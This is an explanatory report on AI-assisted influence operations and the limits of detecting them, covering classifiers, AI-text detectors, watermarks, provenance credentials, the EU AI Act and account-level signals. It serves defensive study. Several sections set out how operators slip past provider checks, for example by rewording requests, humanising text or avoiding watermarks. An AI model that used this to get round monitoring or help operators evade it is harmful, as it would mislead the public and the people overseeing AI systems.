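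In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, the researchers tested how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine damaged health lowered that intention. They did so whether or not they were true, according to *Study*, a news summary from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. The researchers then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook between January and March 2021, and weighted each prediction by the link's views.

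Flagged posts lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged sceptical posts did, but few people saw them. Flagged links received 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of all vaccine links. The researchers estimated that flagged posts lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and that unflagged sceptical posts lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

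A single Chicago Tribune article drew a good part of the views. It reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that health officials were investigating. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the article had 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all flagged posts. The body of the article said the cause of death was uncertain, but many people on Facebook would have seen only the headline. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* describes a separate analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, which found that people had shared 75% of the news links without opening them.

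The 46-fold figure is uncertain. Some of the unflagged posts may have been false, since fact-checkers can't check everything. The experiments measured people's intentions just after they read a headline in a survey, which may not match how people respond when scrolling through a feed. The researchers also calculated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content, but that analysis was exploratory and required a further inference from intention to behaviour.

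It would also be wrong to suppress everything in the unflagged group. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, argues that many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and well founded, and that hiding them could deepen distrust of the media and public institutions. The doctor in the Tribune's story really had died, and readers had a fair interest in knowing that officials were looking into the death.

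Operators can already find published material that is persuasive, accurate and widely read. The study doesn't show that a covert campaign could add much to its effect.

### Mainstream articles in the service of false stories

Some users seem to look for such material. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues examined news links that US Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. They started with a panel of 1.6 million users whom other researchers had matched to voter records, and kept about 420,000 links that at least 20 people had shared. The users were real Americans sharing under identifiable names, so the results concern domestic behaviour, not covert operations.

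The researchers looked for articles from reliable outlets that circulated among people who also shared fake news, which they defined as articles from sites that NewsGuard had marked as regularly publishing false content. For each pair of one reliable and one fake article, they counted the users who had shared both and adjusted for each article's popularity. The reliable articles in the top 1% on this measure formed the "co-shared" group. The control group consisted of articles from the same outlets that fell outside the top 5%.

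Next, they used software to reduce sentences to short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". They collected the statements that recurred in fake news or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and looked for them in the mainstream articles. Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 of these statements, compared with 0.58 for control articles. Right-leaning articles were more likely to contain them, but after the researchers adjusted for the politics of each article's audience, co-shared articles still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing one. They ran 18 versions of the main test, varying the outlets and the list of statements, and 17 gave a significant result.

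The Washington Post once ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". That was true, and it's to be expected in a highly vaccinated country even when the vaccine works. If 90 of every 100 people are vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80%, there would be 18 deaths among the vaccinated for every 10 among the unvaccinated, so the vaccinated would account for 64% of deaths. Someone who shares the headline without the vaccination rate and the vaccine's effectiveness can imply that the vaccine is useless.

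True reports about old events can mislead in the same way. In 2020, people who had shared false stories about postal voting also shared a 2012 New York Times article about faulty postal ballots. Among such users, the most shared of 99 Washington Post articles on postal voting was a history piece about a plot involving postal ballots in the 1864 election.

Goel and colleagues conclude that users "strategically repurpose" mainstream news. Their figures are consistent with that but don't establish it, because people who believe a false story may sincerely share an article that supports it. The main comparison used only the links people shared, not what they wrote alongside them. The researchers checked 100 tweets by hand to see whether people were sharing articles to attack them, and found only three clear cases. The short statements their software extracts from articles are also crude. Because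 it reads one sentence at a time, it can extract "Vaccine cause shingles" from an article that goes on to reject the idea.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

Covert operators use the same kind of material, and researchers could compare one operation's output with and without a language model. DC Weekly posed as an American news site with invented journalists. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) covers 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023, before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site as part of a Russian operation.

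Most of the articles were news copied from elsewhere. The site's operators mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, mainly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The copied articles made the site look like a working newspaper, but its visible success came from this invented story.

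Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and from RT. After that date they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The facts, quotations and pictures usually matched the originals, but searching for the wording no longer turned up the originals. The operators carelessly left some of the model's notes in the published text, including one that described an article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine".

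Other leftover notes show that they had also automated article selection. The model scored candidate articles for importance, and gave 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority. Articles with high scores presumably went on the site, though the notes don't show whether a person made the final choice.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues measured the earlier level over the site's busier months, excluding a lull just before the switch that would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered guns, crime and international news more often, and the increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

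Their evidence that the site covered a wider range of subjects is weaker. They used a statistical model to divide articles among 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each one's topic mix, which is higher when an article is spread more evenly across topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost double but is an increase of about 55%. The average also mainly reflects how much individual articles mix topics, so a site could take up ten new subjects in ten tightly focused articles without raising it. The change in sources, from a few hyperpartisan sites to a broader group, is better evidence that the range widened.

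The researchers tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. People who read an article agreed with its main claim more than people who hadn't, whichever period it came from. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. AI let the operators publish far more without a measurable loss of quality, but it didn't make them more convincing. The survey didn't measure how many readers would have found DC Weekly on their own, because the researchers gave them the articles.

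### One batch of tweets, very different audiences

How many people a post reaches depends heavily on who posts it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation it called "Fish Food", a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The users prompted mostly in Russian, and some of their text appeared under the Rybar name and some on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it. The comments were newly generated opinion, typically praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, so the case is better evidence about reach than about genuine material.

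At least once, a user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. Views ranged from 57, for a tweet from an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, for one from an account with over 600,000 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the gap better than the use of AI to write the text.

That seems right, although the six tweets were not a controlled experiment, since their wording differed. The bigger account also did better for its size, with roughly one view for every four followers against one for every fifteen, so something besides follower count probably mattered, perhaps more active followers or help from X's recommendation system. Still, the same prompt produced a near-total failure and a modest success, and a classifier reading the seven texts could not have told which would be which.

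The same user also promoted REST Media, a news outlet that open-source researchers have linked to Rybar. The user gave ChatGPT a REST article accusing Germany of building up an influence network in Moldova, and three Telegram channels then posted three of the resulting comments, each with a link to the article. To a reader, the posts would look like three separate recommendations.

### Do these operations work?

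Sceptics can point out that most of the operations companies disrupt reach hardly anybody. In "Trolling Stone", OpenAI's name for an operation that defended an alleged cult leader in an Argentine court case, typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions, and the investigators thought the operators wanted the appearance of engagement more than engagement itself. An analyst at the security firm Recorded Future told CyberScoop that posts promoting articles from Doppelganger, a large Russian campaign, got at most "a handful or so of views" each. Even the most-viewed Fish Food tweet had less than 2% of the views of the flagged vaccine posts. Allen and colleagues estimated that those vaccine posts together changed vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points.

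Influence operations can also reach people without changing their minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's best-known campaign, the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts in the 2016 US election. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans repeatedly and checked which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of the exposure was among people who were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

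Operations that use authentic material also have difficulty adding to its effect. A Reuters article already has Reuters' audience, and an account with 800 followers adds very little by linking to it. If the article changes minds, it would probably have changed nearly all of them without the link.

AI hasn't obviously changed this. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) notes that researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, but it documents faster and larger production of what its subtitle calls "AI slop". Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, described on a Lawfare podcast a feedback loop in which fear of influence operations helps explain why so many contractors are in the business. On that view, a public report about an operation nobody noticed may still advertise its operators' services.

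These arguments are strong for the typical operation, but a low average effect still allows for exceptions. The people behind Trolling Stone had only a few hundred followers, yet they apparently got articles into regional Argentine news outlets. In the "No Bell" case, an operator who was probably Russian placed articles on African news sites under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who doesn't seem to exist. An operator who can produce posts cheaply can accept thousands of failures for one success like the yacht story. But No Bell and the yacht story didn't rely on genuine material alone, since both Godsin and the yachts were made up.

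Others answer that persuasion is the wrong test. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, present the argument that Russian operators now mostly try to change what people talk about. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, tracked invented stories about Zelenskyy from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 as they moved through social media and into Google searches. Searches are better evidence than view counts because people choose to search, but some search for a story because they doubt it. It's also unclear how far the finding applies to true stories, since people have less reason to look up something already in the news, such as a rise in electricity prices, than an invented story about a yacht.

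Influence operations can now also reach people through AI chatbots, without needing followers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt describes a fake video that appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. It accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is likely to trust the answer more than a post from a stranger. Here too the content was false, but copied or translated news could reach chatbots in the same way and would contain even less that might trigger a warning.

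Chatbots might also persuade people directly. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. Someone arguing with a chatbot is paying attention and getting answers to their own objections, unlike someone scrolling past a comic strip about capacity auctions. None of the operations described so far worked mainly through long conversations with voters, so this research is a reason to worry about future campaigns, not evidence that the present ones succeed.

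Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, takes a position between the two camps. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), she accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. There is even less evidence about operations built on true material. The large effect estimated in the vaccine study did not involve a covert operator, and Data Center Bandwagon, which did, had almost no audience. Nobody has yet measured how much a covert campaign adds to the effect of a true story already in circulation.

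## What output classifiers and AI-text detectors can and cannot see

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it finds falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating texts, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. The company said it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with the model, to catch abuse without disrupting ordinary users.

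A Russian operation called "Stop News" illustrates the difficulty. Its operators would give ChatGPT a long Russian text and ask it to write a video script based on the text, translate the script into French, and then write a search-friendly description with hashtags. The slanted French material criticised France and the United States over their role in Africa and praised Russia. But a producer at an honest broadcaster with Russian-speaking staff could send the same requests, sometimes about the same events.

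### How a company screens one exchange

An exchange is one user request and the model's answer. Companies usually check each exchange in several layers, though the arrangement varies by company.

The first layer is the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Refusals work best when a request makes its harmful purpose plain. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude refused when a Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources.

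Output classifiers are separate models that score a single request or output for signs of a forbidden use. A company can run one on the request before the main model answers (engineers often call this an input classifier) and another on the answer. Developers train classifiers on examples that people or other models have labelled as acceptable or not, and the score is typically between 0 and 1.

The company then chooses a threshold. If an exchange scores above it, the system may block the answer or send the exchange for review. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also stops more innocent people.

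In the last layer, a person or a more capable model reads the flagged exchange and decides what to do. This helps when the classifier has misread a joke or a quotation. It helps much less with the Stop News scripts, because a careful reading of a French script still doesn't reveal who ordered it. To find out, the reviewer would have to look beyond the single exchange to the account's other activity.

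### The limit on any test that reads only the text

There is a mathematical limit on how well such checks can work, and it applies to human reviewers, current classifiers and any future model.

Let P be the distribution of texts that operations produce, meaning the probability of each possible text, and let Q be the same for ordinary texts. Any test that reads only the text amounts to a list, A, of the texts it flags. Its true-positive rate, the share of operation texts it flags, is P(A). Its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary texts it flags, is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q, or TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between those two probabilities that any list could produce. So for every test:

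true-positive rate − false-positive rate = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. A test can't separate two groups of texts by more than the groups differ. Adding chance to the test, such as by tossing a coin for doubtful texts, doesn't raise this limit, because it only averages the results of several lists.

Suppose a propaganda outfit and a region's ordinary newsrooms use the same chatbot to translate African news. In this invented example, 60% of the outfit's articles criticise French policy, against 20% of the newsrooms'. The two groups otherwise choose from the same critical articles and the same uncritical ones, in the same proportions. The distance between their outputs is then 0.4. The best possible test flags every article that criticises French policy, which catches 60% of the outfit's translations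 and 20% of the newsrooms'. No classifier can widen that gap of 40 percentage points. The test would also be a bad rule, because it would flag journalists for covering a subject.

If the outfit adds harmless articles until only 20% of its translations are critical, the distance falls to zero. Any test that caught 90% of the outfit's translations would then also flag 90% of the newsrooms'.

If everyone uses the same faithful translator, translation can't add a difference between an operator's texts and honest users' texts that the originals lacked. Any test on the translations could be run on the originals by translating them first, so it can't separate the two groups better than the best test on the originals. The originals differ little when the operator uses genuine articles that honest people also want to translate. The remaining difference is mostly in which articles the operator selects,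 and this may be obvious across 500 articles but invisible in one. A clumsy translator can add a difference by leaving odd phrases in the text, but better translation models remove it.

Some clues in a text can still be useful despite this limit. If 2% of an operation's texts contain a phrase that nobody else would write, a test for that phrase would miss the other 98%, but every text it flagged would belong to the operation.

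### One request in 100,000

The rarity of operations would be a second problem even for a classifier that separated the two groups well. The base rate is the share of all requests that belong to an influence operation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base rate is one in 100,000, and that a classifier catches 90% of operation requests and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones.

Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million requests belong to influence operations, and a classifier flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other requests, that adds 999,990 flags, and only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need more than eight years of full-time work to check them all.

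For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%, or nine requests in a million. If the company ran a second, equally good classifier on the flagged requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about one in 13 of the remaining flags would be correct. But the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because both classifiers would be processing the same texts and would tend to misclassify the same innocent ones.

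The example also assumes a more accurate classifier than one could expect in practice. Its error rates require a total variation distance of at least 0.89 between the operation's outputs and legitimate ones, far more than one could expect for faithful translations of real news. At the same base rate, the rule that flagged every article critical of France would be correct about once in 33,000 flags.

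A flag from the first classifier still makes it about ninety times more probable that a request belongs to an operation. That could help an investigator who has other evidence about the account, but the flag alone would be a poor reason to ban anyone.

### AI-text detectors

Social media platforms see users' posts but not the requests users make to a chatbot. They can use an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Some detectors, called zero-shot detectors, measure features such as how predictable the words are under a language model. Others are trained on a large set of texts labelled as human or machine-written.

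*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests of two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on academic abstracts. Neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were in wide use. For abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of those researchers may have used AI to edit their work, so these results don't by themselves disprove detector companies' advertised false-positive rates of below 1%.

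When a language model polished existing abstracts in ways that academic guidelines allow, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of them and GPTZero between 38% and 49%. But the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of AI-written texts that software had reworked to sound more human. A person who openly uses a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone trying to hide that a paragraph was fully generated.

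Changing the threshold didn't solve this. Pangram flagged about 15% of the recent originals and about 80% of the polished abstracts at both 0.4 and 0.6, and it missed slightly more of the AI rewrites at 0.6.

Detectors can do worse outside English, which matters because influence operations work in dozens of languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) finds that detectors trained on English flag human-written Kazakh as machine-written and also miss machine-written Kazakh. Detectors trained further on labelled examples wrongly flagged short human texts, a particular concern because many posts in influence operations are only a sentence or two long. They also failed on text transliterated into another alphabet. Most of these failures have fixable causes, such as thresholds that nobody had calibrated on local human writing.

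The Kazakh researchers also had trouble deciding which of their samples were human. They used public text from before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, but some of it read like machine translation and may not have been written by humans. Detectors are supposed to separate human writing from machine writing, but machine translation mixes the two. If a journalist writes an article in Romanian and software translates it into Russian, the journalist chose the facts and the argument but the software chose the words, so neither label fits well.

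Even a perfect detector would sort texts the wrong way for finding an influence operation:

| | Honest use | Covert operation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | A scholar's article on the publisher's site | The same article on the International Burke Institute's site, under another name |
| AI-written or AI-edited | An immigrant's comment, with the grammar corrected by a chatbot | A Data Center Bandwagon comment from an invented American |

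A platform looking for operations needs to separate the left column from the right, but even a perfect detector would only separate the top row from the bottom.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that the AI developer builds into the text, so detecting it doesn't depend on guesses about style. In one well-known design, a secret key determines how the model's vocabulary is split into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured halves and compare the total with what chance would produce.

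Suppose a text has 200 words, of which 130 come from the favoured halves. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about seven, and would produce 130 or more less than once in 50,000 texts. That is strong evidence of a watermark. With the same proportion in a 20-word comment, 13 words would come from the favoured halves, and chance produces at least that many about 13% of the time. A platform that relied on the second result would wrongly accuse about one human commenter in eight. (Real systems work with fragments of words and differ in their details, but length matters in all of them.)

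The watermark also fades when a person or another model rewords or translates the text, and it is absent if the operator's model never added one. Operators who run a downloaded model can choose one that doesn't add a watermark. Text they copy from human writers has no watermark either, so a detector that finds none is correct.

### Provenance credentials

A provenance credential is a signed record attached to a file, such as a photo. The camera or editing program can compute a short code from the file's contents, add a statement about when and how the picture was made, and sign both with a private cryptographic key. A viewer's software recomputes the code and checks the signature. If the code matches and the signature is valid, the file hasn't changed since it was signed, and the statement came from whoever holds the key.

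Signing documents helps expose forgeries. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic also forged Gendarmerie and Ministry of Defence documents, which Anthropic says were built from original design files. If those bodies had signed all their real documents, a journalist could have noticed the missing signature, even if the letterhead looked genuine.

A content credential can prove where a photograph came from, but not that it is being used honestly. If a fake American persona posts a news agency's signed photograph of people queuing to pay their electricity bills, the credential passes every check, and a careful reader who checks it may trust the post more.

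Material also tends to lose its credentials when people copy it. If Cambridge University Press had signed Yunas Samad's article, anyone with the signed file could have established who published it. But the Burke Institute's operators needed only the words, which they could paste into a new page under another professor's name. The missing credential would not set that page apart, because most honest web pages have none either.

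### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law now requires companies to mark much of what their AI systems produce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places some duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and others on deployers, which use them. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines in July on how to interpret it. Three of the duties bear on influence operations:

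- Providers must design chatbots and AI agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and make a means of detecting the marks available.
- Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

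The marking duty doesn't apply to standard editing, or to systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Commission's examples include grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the Commission added translation only in the final version of the guidelines. Summaries still need a mark, as do paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Systems that only select, rank or reproduce existing content fall outside the duty altogether.

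The labelling duty for text has a different exception, with two conditions. A person must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the review to address the substance and include at least some fact-checking, so a spelling check isn't enough. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

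Applied to the methods that operators use on authentic text, the rules come out roughly like this:

| Method | Must the AI provider mark the text? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting or copying a human-written article | No | No |
| Translating it with AI | No | Probably, unless the editorial exception applies |
| Summarising it with AI | Yes | Yes, unless the editorial exception applies |
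| Rewriting it with AI so that style, structure and meaning change | Yes | Yes, unless the editorial exception applies |

The Commission lists translations that a person has reviewed among the texts that qualify for the editorial exception. From this we can infer that unreviewed translations probably need a label.

The exceptions are sensible for ordinary users, since a newspaper shouldn't have to put a warning on every article that software has translated and an editor has checked. But they mean that several of the main methods for reusing authentic material leave no machine-readable mark. A missing label is also hard to interpret, because the text may be human writing, AI writing that an editor has reviewed, or the work of somebody ignoring the law. An operator who invents journalists is unlikely to label their articles honestly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide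 turnover, but the authorities can impose them only after identifying who is responsible.

The condition about editorial responsibility is more promising because it concerns the people behind a text. Malaysia Pulse couldn't have met it by naming journalists who didn't exist. The Burke Institute names no founder or leader, so it would also have struggled to meet the condition, but the labelling duty wouldn't have applied to its copied articles anyway because humans wrote them.

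The European Commission explains that marking under the guidelines focuses on how content was made, "not on who created the content", and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects ordinary users' privacy, but it also means that a mark can't reveal a hidden speaker or sponsor. The rules for AI agents go a little further. An agent that deals directly with people should disclose both that it's artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. That would cover a bot that argues with voters by itself, but not an operator who generates text with a chatbot and pastes it into a fake account.

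Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) describes Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that the EU published a few days earlier. Its text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It delayed the marking duty only for generative systems already on the market before 2 August, whose providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Publishers don't have to label texts they published before 2 August, but a text generated before that date and published on or after it does need a label.

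### Clues that content checks do find

Operators often reveal themselves in their writing, and especially in their requests to an AI model. A French article about a mine looks the same whether or not its author wanted to hide a Russian source, but an instruction to remove the source's name reveals that aim. An AI company that checks requests therefore has an advantage over a platform that sees only the resulting post. In terms of the earlier limit, adding the request to the text can increase the distance between operations and ordinary users but can never reduce it.

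The instructions to remove state attribution for Malaysia Pulse and to present unverified claims as confirmed were both of this kind. Anthropic also found a Kenyan operator who asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous public comment rather than a coordinated campaign. The Bangladeshi fabricated-news operation ran a program called "fake_news_3.py".

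Such instructions are strong but fallible clues. The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. Operators can also learn to describe their purpose in more innocent terms. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude help score radio staff by criteria that included political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring.

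Other clues remain in the published text, such as the half-translated "Svetofor coalition" on the Burke Institute's site. OpenAI found similar oddities on a linked Telegram channel called "American Observer", whose profile promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Such phrases can be very useful, though most of an operation's texts contain none. They point to the language a writer or translator started from but don't identify an employer. *Svetofor* alone could come from a speaker of Russian or of several other Slavic languages, and plenty of honest people write awkward English.

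Some mistakes show how the operators worked. A caption in a Stop News video used the French word *ces* ("these") instead of *ses* ("his", "her" or "its"). The two words sound alike, and ChatGPT's translation had used the right one. OpenAI inferred that somebody had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

Surface signs of AI writing lose their value once operators know about them. After months of online discussion about long dashes as one such sign, OpenAI reported that a scam network was apparently removing them from its text. The same report describes a Chinese-origin operation that left so many long dashes in its posts that investigators named it "Nine—emdash Line", a pun on the nine-dash line, the boundary China claims in the South China Sea.

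AI companies can also search the internet for text their models produced. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly. For one of the Moldovan texts, it found a single exact match, on Telegram, while RIA Novosti used slightly changed headlines. A long exact match practically rules out coincidence, but two people could easily write the same six-word comment. Even a genuine match shows only that the post's text came from the chatbot. The user may have given the text to a colleague or client, and any press officer who drafts announcements with a chatbot would produce matches too. The method is most useful for confirming where a suspicious user's work ended up.

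Investigators can also start from a published page and search for the original it was copied from, which exposed the Burke Institute's copied articles. Journalists and academics can do this too, because it doesn't require a chatbot company's private records, but they first need a reason to suspect the page.

The fabricated parts of mixed operations are the easiest for content checks to catch. For the Malaysian dossiers, Claude's own research found nothing to support the allegations against named people. One of the Iranian operations attributed false claims to the American research organisations CSIS, Brookings and RAND, which can each say whether they published them. In the "Nine—emdash Line" case, accounts shared a video that supposedly showed Philippine President Marcos using drugs. The Philippine government had already denounced it as deepfaked or digitally altered. The same operation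 also posted about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea, which a fact-checker might need weeks to assess.

One detectable piece of an operation can lead investigators to material that would have passed every check. OpenAI began its Burke Institute investigation with AI-generated social media posts, followed them to the website, and then found the scholarship the operators had copied.

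## What an AI company can see in an account's history

In the "No Bell" case, a user had ChatGPT write an article arguing that the president of Angola deserves the Nobel Peace Prize, and told the model that the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI found that the same user had at other times pasted in edits in Russian and attributed them to a manager. A check on the article's text alone would pass it, because the argument is ordinary commentary. Readers of the African news sites where the operation placed its articles also saw only the finished text.

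Account-level signals are evidence from one user's history, such as the language of the prompts, repeated tasks, log-in patterns and uploaded documents. AI companies hold a lot of this evidence because people explain themselves to chatbots. Operators get a more useful article if they tell the model what the article is for and what their boss objects to.

### The signals in the reports

In several cases, operators prompted a model in one language while posing as people who would use another. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users who prompted in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts by Americans from various backgrounds. The Burke Institute's promoters prompted in Russian for posts that were mostly in English. Antoniuk reports that the Iranians behind seven invented journalists mainly used Persian. Social media platforms never see these prompts. The persona matters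 more than the language, because many people draft in their own language and publish in another. Someone who asks for a comment first from an American mother and then from an American retiree is posing as several people, whereas a Chinese engineer who wants help with an English comment is trying to sound fluent.

The characters users type and the hours they are active can suggest where they are. In the "Silver Lining Playbook" case, users drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy inviting American officials and analysts to paid consultations. They typed in the Simplified characters of mainland China, though people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI suspected they were trying to recruit sources, so this wasn't an influence operation, but the same clues would apply to one.

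Those users connected through a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. Using a VPN is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia and even a student in Moscow who wants help with homework has to use one.

Operators also ask for more text than one person would use. In Trolling Stone, the campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates, according to OpenAI. Somebody with an opinion may want help polishing a comment but rarely needs a fixed number of comments every day. Advertising agencies do, so a quota is stronger evidence of an influence operation when the accounts are supposed to be ordinary people.

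Instructions in an account's prompts can reveal an editorial line that the output doesn't show. The people behind "Tech and Tariffs" specified that their content leave out Xi Jinping and include only President Trump, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Most cartoonists drawing American tariffs would show Trump alone anyway, so nobody looking at such a cartoon would notice an omission.

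Some operators save their instructions in files and reuse them, so investigators can look for the same instructions across sessions. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor, ran much of its hacking through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic found that the human operator stepped in mainly to edit the "skills", the instruction files that directed the work. An influence operation could keep its personas and house style in such a file.

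An AI company can use links between accounts to tell that the same people produced an article and the public reaction to it. On 26 October 2025, a Russian-speaking user in the Trolling Stone network edited a purported refutation of Rolling Stone Argentina's reporting. The article appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, and the network then posted comments citing it to criticize the magazine. OpenAI could see that one group of ChatGPT users was behind the article and the comments, which readers would have taken for the work of a journalist and some annoyed members of the public.

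Payment records could also connect accounts. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) reports that investigators at All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man coordinating the activities of Politology, a Russian influence network, in the Central African Republic.

The most revealing signals are the documents that users bring. Fish Food's main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including a network of amplifiers and paid articles in French-language media. The same user had it edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI couldn't find any activity on the ground that matched these pitches, so the plans may never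 have been carried out, but the documents are still revealing because few honest users would have anything like them to translate.

Anthropic warns, however, that the sophistication of a hacking operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a well-funded team. Fluent English and a professional-looking website have probably become less reliable clues too.

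### How weak signals add up

Investigators can combine signals by multiplying odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an influence operation, so the odds before anyone looks at an account are 1 to 99,999. Suppose also that each of ten signals appears in 60% of operation accounts and 20% of ordinary ones. Finding one of them multiplies the odds by three, and finding all ten gives:

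(1 / 99,999) × 3¹⁰ = 59,049 / 99,999 ≈ 0.59

Odds of 0.59 to 1 equal a probability of about 37% (0.59/1.59). A single signal would have raised it to only three in 100,000. Ten signals together justify a close look but not a ban, because about 63 of every 100 accounts with this record would belong to innocent people.

The calculation assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that among operation accounts, and likewise among ordinary ones, having one signal makes the others no more or less likely. But real signals overlap. Someone who lives in Russia will probably prompt in Russian and work Moscow hours, and has to use a VPN to reach ChatGPT. Once an investigator knows where the user lives, these clues add very little. If seven of the ten signals reflect the same fact about the user, they count as one, leaving the account with four independent signals, and the probability falls from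 37% to less than 0.1%.

| Independent signals | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.08% |
| 6 | 729 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 6% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 37% |

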